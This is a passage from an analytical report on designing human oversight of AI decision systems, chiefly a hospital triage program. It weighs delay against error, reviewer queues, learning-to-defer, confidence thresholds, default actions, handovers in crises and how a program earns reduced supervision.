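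The calculation also assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model AI agents that continue with other parts of a task while a question is pending, and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. The model assigns separate costs to each period of delay, to interrupting the person and to the person's answer. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can work while it waits. If the nurse always takes exactly four minutes, and the program needs three of them to collect a pulse and blood pressure anyway, only one minute counts as delay. At 3 a minute, the cost of approval then falls from 14 to 5, the same as the cost of letting the machine act alone.

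### What changes when someone can undo the action

With the numbers above, the loss under supervision is 5.5 − 2v, where v is the share of an error's harm that an override undoes. This is lower than the loss with the machine alone only if v is above a quarter. Even if every override undid all the harm, the loss would still be 3.5, which is more than the loss from requiring approval first for the routine follow-up, because the supervisor misses 60% of the errors and so never overrides them.

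If nobody can undo the harm, supervising the machine is worse than letting it act alone, but requiring approval first is not always the best choice. In the top row of the table, the cost is 5 when the machine acts alone and 14 when a human must approve first, however irreversible the action.

Common approval rules overlook the cost of delay. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents browse the web and handle files for a user. It requires approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, and when in doubt. The rule suits purchases, one of its own examples, because a shopper usually loses little by waiting. It would be dangerous for an adrenaline injection during a severe allergic reaction, because it would delay the injection for being irreversible even though the lost minutes can't be recovered either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework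 for AI in software security, lists reversibility and time-criticality as separate criteria, which makes it easier to see when they conflict.

Where actions are reversible, people seem to move from approving them to supervising them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's AI models, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

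The expected-loss comparison would favor this for work that is easy to undo. The figures are weaker evidence about other settings, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The figures also rely on Anthropic's own model to classify actions as irreversible, and 0.8% of actions could still cause most of the harm.

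Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects as well as the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the consequences that remain after someone restores a system as a separate problem, and proposes measuring them and their cost. A nurse who moves the man with the ankle injury back up the queue restores his place but not the time he has lost. To estimate v, the hospital should compare the outcomes of patients moved late to the right queue with those of patients who were in it from the start.

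### How the error rates change the answer

The more often the machine is wrong, the longer it is worth waiting for approval. In the illustration, approval beats the machine alone once the machine's error rate exceeds 14% for the patient struggling to breathe, 4% for the infection and 2.04% for the follow-up. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for choosing between an AI agent and a chat assistant. An agent that saves time can be the better choice even if it is less reliable, as long as the gap in reliability is smaller than the value of the time saved divided by the cost of a failure.

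Supervision is the best option only within a range of error rates. If the program's error rate fell to 1%, the expected cost would be 1 without the supervisor and 1.18 with her, so supervision would no longer be worthwhile. The break-even error rate is about 1.6%. At an error rate of 10%, the expected cost is 7.3 with supervision and 10 with the program alone. Requiring approval is then the best option for the infection, with an expected cost of 4, but the figure for the patient struggling to breathe is still 14.

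The nurse's error rate matters just as much. If she were wrong in 4% of cases instead of 2%, requiring her approval for the infection would result in a harm of 6, more than letting the machine act alone. If she were no more accurate than the program, her approval would only add delay. Her error rate when working alone may also be the wrong figure to use because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the machine's verdict first no longer judges independently of it. The hospital needs to know how often she is wrong after seeing the program's proposal.

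An average error rate can also hide periods when errors are more frequent. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed 163 sessions of AI coding agents and 950 runs of other multi-step tasks. In both datasets, statistical models that accounted for recent errors predicted later errors better than models that did not. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. If a program that is usually wrong in 5% of cases were wrong in 20% just after a mistake, the choice for the patient struggling to breathe would change. During that period, the cost of letting the machine act alone would be 20, compared with 14 for approval and 14.1 for supervision.

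Errors can also affect later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how many of an agent's actions a person should review. If errors do not spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, the harm from each action starts at a third of the cost of review, but reviewing about a fifth of the actions is still best. The share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread, and few organisations will know the actual rate.

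### Whether every loss fits on one scale

Some people will object that a seizure, two hours in a waiting room and a nurse's lost break are different kinds of loss, and that assigning them numbers like 100 and 0.5 only makes a value judgement look like arithmetic. Mirsky and colleagues observe that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that combining their views into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

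People disagree about when an AI agent should act without asking, even in small matters. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged whether an agent should act or first check with its user in 156 scenarios, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Their agreement on whether the agent should go ahead was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Three students are a small panel, but triage gives hospital staff and patients far more to disagree about.

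A hospital that requires approval has already traded delay against error, even if it hasn't written down any numbers, but it may not have made the trade well. The choice often needs much less than a complete scale for comparing harms. To decide between approval and the machine alone, clinicians only have to judge whether a wrong decision is worse than 133 minutes of delay. Both harms fall on the same patient, so they can often answer without putting a value on a life.

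When the losses fall on different people, the hospital can use a range of estimates for their relative size. Suppose a hypothetical program halves under-triage from the 3.3% recorded for nurses in the large Californian study to 1.65%, but raises over-triage from 28.9% to 50%. If the loss from an under-triaged patient is set at 100 and the loss from an over-triaged patient at 2, the average loss per patient is 3.9 with the nurses and 2.65 with the program. If the loss from an over-triaged patient is 10, the averages are 6.2 and 6.65. The break-even point is about 7.8. People whose estimates range from 1 to 5 can therefore agree to use the program without agreeing on the number. If their estimates range from 5 to 12, they need to settle whether the number is above or below 7.8.

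Scerri and colleagues similarly varied the weights in their model. Near the settings they used, small changes in the weights given to postponing a meeting or to colleagues' time made little difference to what Friday did. Varying the value of holding the meeting without the user across its range changed Friday's actions much more, so a group with different priorities would need to set that weight more carefully.

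People refuse to accept some losses whatever the benefit, and an organisation can use fixed prohibitions for these. Electric Elves users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. If another plan was available, the software discarded any plan that might break a prohibition before it compared expected utilities, so gains elsewhere could not justify an exception. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends blocking an AI agent's forbidden actions first, then approving low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. The hospital's rule against putting newborns in the slower queue is a prohibition of this kind.

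A ban on acting without approval can leave a patient waiting for a nurse who never answers, so it needs a default action for that case. It can also conflict with another rule. A hospital might forbid the program to move anyone out of a resuscitation bay without approval, but also require it to keep one bay free. If every bay is full and no nurse is available to approve a move, the program cannot obey both rules. Scerri and colleagues' method puts the prohibition first, though designers can reverse that order. It can also warn users about a conflict beforehand so they can decide which rule to follow.

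## Sharing out scarce human attention among cases

So far, this report has compared delay with error for one patient at a time. But if the nurse needs three minutes to approve each of the triage program's decisions, a thousand approvals take 50 hours away from other patients. A level of human control that suits one case may therefore fail for a thousand. The hospital has to choose which decisions she reviews, and the most difficult ones are often a poor choice.

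### Which cases gain most from a person

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that an organisation should decide case by case what to automate. They give each case a triage score, which is the person's expected error minus the machine's. The organisation automates the cases with the highest scores and gives people those with the lowest, where people most outperform the machine. There is little reason to spend a person's time on a difficult case that both would get wrong.

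Suppose the nurse can review one of three patients. For the first, the program has a 30% chance of being wrong and she has a 28% chance. For the second, the figures are 12% and 2%, and for the third, 1% and 3%. The first patient is the hardest to rate, but the nurse's review would reduce the chance of error by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for the second. For the third, it would raise the chance of error by 2 points. She should review the second patient, unless an error would harm the first more than five times as much. The length of each review also matters, because in the time of one ten-minute review that averts 15 units of expected harm, she could do five two-minute reviews that avert 6 units each.

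Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which show whether diabetes has damaged the retina badly enough for the patient to need a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph separately, and a group of doctors had then agreed on a final grade, which served as the right answer. The error rate was about 5.5% for the doctors' individual grades and about 4% for a neural network's. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the network lowered it to about 3.5%.

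Part of the gain came from differences in the network's accuracy between photographs. It made no errors on roughly 40% of them, but doctors were less likely than the network to be wrong on about 5%. The rest of the gain came from doctors' freed time. If the network handles half the photographs, two doctors can review each of the others for the same total effort. These error rates are for a 2019 network and are a poor guide to current ones, but dividing the work still makes sense wherever people and machines make different mistakes.

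The ranking depends on predicting where doctors or the diagnostic network will be wrong. Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict where doctors would disagree and another to predict where the diagnostic network would err. Ranking by these predictions beat both full automation and giving every photograph an equal share of human effort. Ranking by the diagnostic network's own uncertainty also beat both, but by a smaller margin. Ranking by the errors that the doctors and the network actually made did much better than either method, though nobody can know those errors in advance. Raghu and colleagues therefore suggest that work on predicting errors might now improve results more than work on diagnosis.

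They also considered a planner who regards a machine's mistake as far worse than a doctor's. Even that planner should automate some cases, because the network made no errors on the 44% of photographs ranked as safest to leave to it. But the test set was small, so this result doesn't guarantee that the network would make no errors on similar photographs from a larger group of patients.

### Learning when to hand a case over

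Deferral is the system's handing of a case to a person instead of deciding it, and a "learning to defer" system learns from data when to do so. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace the modern form to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. They set out the ideal rule for a system that can call on several experts:

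1. Estimate the probability of each possible answer and pick the likeliest.
2. Treat that probability as the system's own chance of being right.
3. Estimate, for this particular case, each expert's chance of being right.
4. Decide without help if the system's chance is at least as high as the best expert's. Otherwise, hand the case to that expert.

If the triage program calculates a 70% probability that a patient belongs in the slower queue, and a nurse judges 90% of such patients correctly, the case goes to the nurse. If the program's probability is 96%, the program decides. The rule would not have sent the man with the swollen ankle to a nurse if the program had calculated a 97% probability that he could wait.

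Learning step 3 takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to find out what each expert would have said about the same cases. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) note in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that standard training consults every expert on every example. Their method consults at most one expert per example, and only on the examples where the answer would be most informative. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the consultations.

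Training can also leave a useful specialist unused. Montreuil and colleagues examine methods that score all the possible answers and all the experts against each other. One such method rewards only one correct expert per example and lowers the scores of any others who were also right. A toxicologist who excels at rare poisonings could therefore lose out to a generalist who started with a slightly higher score. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy separately, and in tests on synthetic data their method kept the rare specialists in use.

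The four-step rule counts only errors, so it ignores how much of the expert's time it uses. It sends the nurse every case on which she is just one percentage point more accurate than the program, even if she already has a dozen waiting.

### How a queue forms

Reviewer capacity is the number of cases the available people can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 20 cases an hour. If n cases arrive per hour on average, then in the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is 60/(20 − n) minutes.

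| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases taking more than six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 37% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 82% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 90% |

The reviewer has enough time for all the cases in every row, but they arrive at irregular intervals. She cannot use idle minutes from a quiet period to review five cases that later arrive together. The closer she is to full capacity, the longer each bunch takes to clear, and at 20 arrivals an hour the queue grows without limit.

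The model assumes that cases arrive at random, vary widely in review time and are reviewed strictly in order of arrival. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time would be 16.5 minutes at 18 arrivals an hour and 31.5 minutes at 19. These are long-run averages, and a reviewer who starts with no backlog may finish the shift before the queue grows to that level. A pilot lasting one shift can therefore make an approval step look quicker than it will be.

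Adding approvals can delay the urgent cases they were meant to protect. Suppose the nurse approves ten urgent decisions an hour, and each takes six minutes on average, including the wait for her attention. After an incident, the hospital also requires her approval for eight routine decisions an hour, and the average for urgent ones rises to half an hour. It later adds one more routine decision an hour, and the average rises to an hour. Each added approval takes three minutes of her time, but its main effect is to lengthen the wait for the patients queuing behind it.

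At 19 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to just under four. Each reviewer would then be busy a little less than half the time, and a manager looking for savings could easily mistake the idle time for waste.

The department could also have the reviewer always take urgent cases next. If two of the 18 cases an hour are urgent, those two get a decision in about six minutes on average and the other 16 in about 33. But the program has to identify the urgent cases correctly. It rated the man with the ankle as someone who could wait, so his case would join the slower queue, delaying the review that might catch the mistake.

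### Deferring less when the queue is long

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build the queue into the decision to defer. In their model, a language model answers a stream of questions and attaches a level of confidence to each answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts, who may have others waiting. The best policy defers an answer if

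h < 1 − M(b) / cₑ

where h is the chance that the answer is right, cₑ is the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) is the full cost of deferring when b questions are already waiting. M(b) includes the review itself and the extra waiting that it causes for later questions. It rises with the length of the queue, so the threshold falls and the system accepts answers that it would have deferred at a quieter time.

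The main experiments used penalties of 1 for each wrong answer, 0.25 for each review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. With these values, the threshold below which an answer goes to an expert never rises above about 0.69, even when the queue is empty, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right is never sent for review.

The system's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at the start and can be measured only on answers that it defers and an expert reviews. A few lucky early results can therefore leave the accuracy estimate permanently too high, because the system stops deferring answers at that level of confidence and receives no more reviews that could correct the estimate. KL-PBD, the algorithm Saketos and colleagues propose, guards against this by using the lowest accuracy that is still statistically plausible given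 the reviews so far. It defers more at first and less as evidence accumulates.

They simulated 100,000 questions, measuring confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On questions from medical examinations, this confidence was nearly worthless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated confidence as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss (the excess over a policy that knew the true accuracies) as the best version of the algorithm. On two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide, this policy worked about as well as KL-PBD. Allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next arrived.

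The model assumes that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful for every question. A hospital would have to replace both assumptions. A policy that withdraws human review when the department is busiest is also uncomfortable, because although it may be the best use of too few nurses, it can hide how few there are. The department should therefore count the cases that a nurse would have reviewed if the queue had been empty. For the same reason, it should not base patients' urgency ratings on the number of free beds.

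### When attention is worth more elsewhere

The earlier comparison of expected losses left out other demands on the nurse's time. For the routine follow-up, it gave a loss of 2.04 with approval, 3.9 with supervision and 5 with the machine alone. Suppose that on a busy afternoon each review displaces other work worth 4 in the same units, and monitoring displaces work worth 1.5. The loss rises to 6.04 with approval and 5.4 with supervision, but stays at 5 with the machine alone. The machine should therefore decide alone, even though the nurse is more accurate and the patient could easily wait for her. Approval gives a lower loss than the machine alone only if the work it displaces is worth less than 2.96.

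People leave the loop for two reasons, and an organisation should record which one applies. With automatic emergency braking, nobody has time to intervene, and hiring more people would not help. With the routine follow-up, the nurse has time to intervene, but other patients need her more. A quiet night or a new colleague could free her to intervene, so the hospital should reconsider leaving her out of the loop whenever its staffing or the number of patients changes.

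### Choosing a confidence threshold

Few organisations calculate the value of displaced work. Most often they set a confidence threshold, and the system acts when its stated probability of being right is above, say, 95% and refers the rest to people. This can work well. The developers' paper *Osler* (2026) presents medical models that choose answers from a fixed set. Sending the least confident 20% of one model's answers about clinical documents to people raised accuracy to 98.2%.

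*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which a system scored how well the evidence supported each diagnosis and automatically accepted the better-supported half. Of the accepted diagnoses, 98.9% were correct, and 96.6% of all misdiagnoses were in the half sent to clinicians. These figures imply that about three in ten of the diagnoses sent to clinicians were wrong, so the system directed their attention well, but they still had to review half of all cases.

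Bontrup (November 2026) found a similar proportion for emergencies. With a 5% error margin, the best model could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users, leaving someone or something else to decide for the other half. If 36 people an hour used such a service, 18 would go to the reviewer who can handle 20, and each would wait half an hour on average for a decision. With 40 users an hour, she would never catch up. A looser margin would shorten her queue, but more of the users the model decided for would get a wrong answer.

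Caution about emergencies can also fill the review queue. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares five models on 453 conversations in which a person might have needed emergency care. One of them, Jev, sent none of the 134 non-emergencies to immediate emergency care, but it put 61 (46%) in a middle category for conditional emergencies. If a hospital had a nurse check every case in that category, the nurse would have to review nearly half of the non-emergencies.

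The share of answers that a person reviews can also understate the work. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) evaluates models that answered 25 questions about each report. When a reviewer checked one model's less confident answers, 40% of the total, the overall score rose to 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But at every confidence threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of the reports contained an answer that needed checking, so a reviewer had to open nearly all of them. With 25 questions per report, if one answer in ten were doubtful and these were scattered at random, 93% of reports would contain at least one.

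A threshold also doesn't carry over from one task to another. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.95 to three tasks. In checking answers, 28% of cases met the threshold, and 99.2% of those were right. In choosing the better of two responses, 38% met it, and 86.7% of those were right. In rating responses on a scale, fewer than 2% met it, and only 69.3% of those were right. A hospital therefore can't predict from the threshold alone how much work reviewers will have or how many errors will get past them. It has to test several thresholds on its own cases and choose the one that defers the fewest cases while meeting its accuracy target.

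Sometimes no confidence threshold can meet the accuracy target. *Beveridge* (2026), another paper by developers, reports that five general-purpose language models each gave their highest confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. A threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence, and fewer than 95% of each model's highest-confidence answers were correct. None of the five could therefore take over any decisions at a 95% target, though many of their answers were correct.

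### When confidence misleads

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration matters because a 95% confidence threshold is of little use if the model is right in only 79% of the cases above it. But calibration alone isn't enough. If 5% of patients have an emergency, a program that gave every patient a 5% chance of one would be perfectly calibrated, but the nurse could not use it to decide whom to see first.

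*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a small model whose confidence differed from its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points on average in a triage test. The model achieved this by answering no for 85% of the patients, and it missed two thirds of those at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index. A buyer who compared models by calibration alone might have chosen it.

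The wording of the question also affected the results. When the test asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", models answered yes even for patients who were urgent but stable, for whom the test's correct answer was no. A different wording eliminated those errors and raised the accuracy of five larger models by 15 to 25 percentage points. In a hospital, the original question would have sent the nurse many patients who did not need her immediately. The test used short written descriptions, and real patients may be harder to assess. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of language models for triage use simulated scenarios or curated data.

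In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when a stricter confidence threshold makes the remaining decisions more accurate. Accuracy improves at every step only if the newly excluded decisions are never more accurate, on average, than those kept. In tests that included hospital records, this condition mostly held where the system was uncertain because it had little data on a case. It failed in film recommendations when tastes changed. Confidence based on the number of past observations then did no better than withholding decisions at random, because the observations described old preferences. Measuring the disagreement between several models helped but did not fully solve the problem. A triage program could fail in the same way if the early symptoms of a new infection resembled those of thousands of harmless colds in its records.

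Reviewers who see only the deferred cases would be slow to notice problems in the rest. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* makes this point about banks, where language models decide which customers resemble people on a sanctions list.

That 2026 paper recommends drawing the sample for human review from the alerts a model dismisses rather than those it escalates, because the risk lies in the dismissed ones. In triage, this means having a nurse check a random sample of the patients whom the program confidently sent to the slower queue. The checks take some of her time, but they provide evidence of how often the program is wrong in cases nobody would otherwise review.

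### Who gets deferred

Systems rarely defer the same share of cases from every class. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, including one based on the approach of Raghu and colleagues. The rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. That may be sensible, since predictions tend to be less reliable for conditions that were rare in the training data, but it means the reviewer sees a higher proportion of rare cases than the system receives.

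The change can affect the reviewer's accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for people who saw smooth galaxies in nine-tenths of their pictures. The volunteers were not experts and got no feedback, so the drop may not be the same size for nurses. The result still casts doubt on step 3 of learning to defer, which assumes that an expert's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the other cases in the queue.

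These were classes of image, but the same thing can happen to groups of people. Suppose the program is less sure about patients who give their history through an interpreter, so it defers 40% of them to a nurse, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a review adds 30 minutes, deferral adds an average of 12 minutes to the wait for patients with an interpreter and 3 minutes for the rest. The deferred patients do get a nurse's judgement, so whether the group is worse off depends on how urgent their cases are.

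Overconfidence harms the group in the opposite way. Suppose the program defers 10% of both groups, but its unreviewed decisions are wrong for 2% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. The overall error rate is 2.8%, which would meet a hospital's 3% limit. Doku notes that Madras and colleagues presented deferral as a way to improve both fairness and accuracy, but a single threshold can't do that if the same stated confidence corresponds to different error rates for different patients. The hospital has to measure errors and waiting times separately for each group. A random check of 5% of the unreviewed decisions would include only four or five patients with an interpreter for every thousand patients, so the hospital needs to sample that group more heavily to find the problem.

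## Setting defaults and changing the supervision level

Once a department has chosen its supervision levels, it has to turn them into rules that the night staff can follow without a meeting. For each class of decision, the rules should specify what the program may do alone, when it calls a person, how long it waits for an answer, and its default action, which is what it does if no answer comes in time. Four of the triage program's decisions might have these rules:

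| Decision | What the program may do alone | When it calls a person | Longest wait | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summon the resuscitation team | Summon it | Never beforehand | None | Act |
| Place a patient in the slower queue | Propose the place | Every time (triage nurse) | 20 minutes | Take a reversible step: put the patient in the main queue |
| Book the only free scanner | Reserve it for 15 minutes | Every time (radiographer) | 5 minutes | Pass the request to the nurse in charge of the shift |
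| Send a patient home before a doctor has seen them | Draft the paperwork | Every time (triage nurse) | No limit | Hold: the patient stays |

The wait has to leave enough time for the default to work. If a patient has six minutes before lasting harm and getting oxygen to her takes two, the program can wait four minutes at most. If the default is to page a second nurse, who may need three minutes to answer and two more to get her the oxygen, the program can wait only one.

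If the program calls a person only for some cases, the list of triggers matters more, because every other case goes ahead without approval. Utah lets a few companies test software that renews existing prescriptions, and each agreement lists conditions under which the software must hand over to a clinician. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention a worsening condition, a mismatch in the patient's records and a request for a human. For Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, the office also lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy. Under the agreements, companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. A hospital should copy this, because a supplier that charges for each case its program decides alone would profit from a short list of triggers.

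### When nobody answers

Acting is the best default when harm grows quickly and a wrong action would do less damage than waiting. It helps if the action can be undone, but an adrenaline injection can be the right default even though it cannot be undone. Holding is better when waiting does little harm and a mistake, such as wrongly sending a patient home, would be hard to reverse. A reversible step works when something has to happen soon but the final decision can wait. Passing the case to a second person makes sense when the decision needs human judgement and there is still time for that person to respond. They may not answer either, so the chain has to end in one of the other three defaults.

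Holding can fail when many cases need an answer at once, even though it seems cautious. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. In his view, Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they had trouble. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the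 possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake or fire.

Stopping is a reasonable default for one car at a doubtful crossing, but when hundreds of cars follow the same rule, each one that stops may block others. The main-queue default in the table has the same weakness. It protects one patient whose proposal goes unanswered, but if fifty go unanswered, people with sprains fill the main queue and the seriously ill wait behind them. A department should therefore limit how often a default can run before another rule takes over.

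### Changing the level during operation

Methnani and colleagues use the term "variable autonomy" for systems whose level of autonomy can change while they run, from full human control to full autonomy. Designers have to decide in advance what changes, who may change it, when and why.

Changing the supervision level may alter the program's permissions, the number of tasks it has or the information it can use. For example, a department could stop the program from assigning patients to the slower queue but still let it summon the resuscitation team. In some systems only a person may change the level, and that person needs information showing when a change is due. In others the program may change it too, so its designers have to specify the conditions. The change can be pre-emptive, as when the ambulance service warns of a motorway pile-up, or corrective, as when the nurse has already fallen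 behind.

Tightening supervision should usually be easier than loosening it. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a scheme for teams that share office work with AI, lets any team member reduce the AI's autonomy without formal approval, but requires several periods of good results before anyone increases it. This difference counteracts the pressure to delegate too early. In the department, any nurse could restore the approval requirement for the slower queue, but only the nurse in charge could lift it, and only under a written rule.

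### Handing over in a crisis

The nurse supervising the program may not respond to an alert. Methnani and colleagues warn that in high-risk situations, assuming someone can take over immediately and without disruption can lead to severe miscoordination and failure of the whole system. If the program gives up control as soon as it sends an alert, nobody is in control while the nurse is busy with another patient. The program should keep control until she accepts it, and carry out the default action if she doesn't.

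The reverse problem is that the nurse and the program both act. Mirsky and colleagues point out that some actions may already be under way when control changes hands. Suppose the nurse takes over the queue and gives the last free bed to a man with chest pain, but a minute earlier the program sent a porter to fetch another patient for it. The porter then has to choose between two opposite instructions, as the crew did at Überlingen. When the nurse accepts control, the program should therefore start nothing new and show her what it has already started. The board should also show everyone whether the nurse or the program has control.

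A handover can fail even if the nurse answers at once, because she may lack the context, time or expertise to decide. The alert should show which patient is in trouble, what has changed, what the program will do next and when. More detail may slow her down.

Methnani and colleagues also describe transfers in the other direction, where the system takes control from a person who is unresponsive or under extreme stress. The system can easily detect that a deadline has passed, but it may mistake a nurse who is thinking for one who has frozen. It would be safer to let the system take control only after a deadline the nurse knew beforehand, and to let her take control back with one click.

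### A surge from start to finish

Suppose that on an ordinary day the triage nurse approves 12 of the program's decisions an hour, eight to place a patient in the slower queue and four to send a patient home. She can review 20 an hour, so by the queue formula used earlier, a decision takes 7.5 minutes on average, including the wait. If a flu outbreak then doubles arrivals, the program sends her 24 decisions an hour, four more than she can review, and the backlog grows.

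The department's surge rule starts when seven decisions are waiting or under review. Seven decisions take 21 minutes to review, so the next patient proposed for the slower queue would probably reach the 20-minute limit and go to the main queue unchecked. On ordinary days, the backlog is that long less than 3% of the time. After arrivals double, the backlog takes about 45 minutes on average to reach seven, so the nurse in charge may also start the rule early if she knows a surge is coming.

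Under the surge rule, most placements in the slower queue take effect at once, and the nurse supervises them on the board. She must still approve two kinds of decision. One is sending patients home, now eight an hour, because she can't easily call them back. The other is placing patients in the slower queue when they take insulin or have a dangerous or missing vital sign. Suppose there are two of these an hour.

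That leaves ten approvals an hour. Watching the board takes a quarter of her time, so she can review 15 cases an hour instead of 20, and a decision takes about 12 minutes on average, including the wait. Patients wait longer than on an ordinary day, but the backlog no longer grows. Four more exceptions an hour would raise the average to an hour, so the department has to limit them.

Under the rule, the department also pages a second reviewer. Two reviewers could get all 24 decisions approved in under five minutes each on average, so the looser level only has to last until the second reviewer arrives. If nobody is available, the looser level ends when the number of decisions that would ordinarily need approval has stayed below 15 an hour for a full hour. At 15 an hour, with one nurse and the ordinary rules, approval would take an average of 12 minutes per decision, the same as during the surge.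 If the department returned to the ordinary rules at 19 an hour, the average would climb towards an hour and the surge rule would soon start again. The rule lapses after four hours unless the nurse in charge renews it and records why.

By then, 56 patients may have entered the slower queue without approval. If 2% of them were hidden emergencies, the group would include about one. The nurse should therefore first check the patients who are still waiting, and the hospital should follow up with those who have left.

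A surge in patients slows approval, but it doesn't show that the program is reliable without approval. During a surge, the department should move decisions only to a supervision level at which the program has already proved reliable for those patients, even if approval is still the better choice on quiet days. Waymo had to pause its service during the power cut and changed its rule afterwards. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and is now giving the cars more information about outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

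### How a program earns less supervision

A new program should start by running silently alongside the staff. It rates every patient, but the nurses don't see its ratings, and the hospital later compares both sets of ratings with what happened to the patients. If the results are good, the program starts proposing decisions for a nurse to approve. Its decisions take effect under supervision only after this approval stage. Without the silent stage, the hospital would have no independent nurse ratings to compare with the program's.

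The number of cases needed depends on how rare a miss has to be. If the program's real miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n true emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate when there are no misses. Showing that the program misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of emergencies needed rises to about 4,700.

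Few of the patients who look suitable for the slower queue are emergencies. If 2% of low-priority cases are hidden emergencies, like the man with the swollen ankle, it takes about 150,000 cases to find 3,000 of them. A department with 100 low-priority patients a day would need more than four years, and would have to find out what happened to every patient.

Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and finish in about five months, although a program that works well across all ten may still do badly in one. A hospital can also test the program on old records that its developers didn't use for training, but these contain only what the nurses wrote down. Or it can settle for the weaker claim of fewer than one miss in 100, which takes 300 emergencies, or about 15,000 low-priority cases, to show. That might justify moving from approval to supervision, where a nurse can still catch some of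 the misses, but it is weak evidence for leaving everyone out of the loop.

Utah's pilots have similar stages but use much smaller numbers. For Legion Health's first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy and has to agree with the software more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and have to agree more than 99% of the time before the company moves to random monthly samples. The first threshold allows four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. The second allows nine, which is compatible with about 1.6%. If a physician ought to stop one renewal in 100, the first 250 requests would include only two or three such cases, too few to show whether the software recognises them.

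These numbers may be enough for routine renewals of familiar medicines, but they would be far too small for emergency triage. The Utah office has kept emergency and acute care out of its pilots. It requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and a company that misses a benchmark does not advance.

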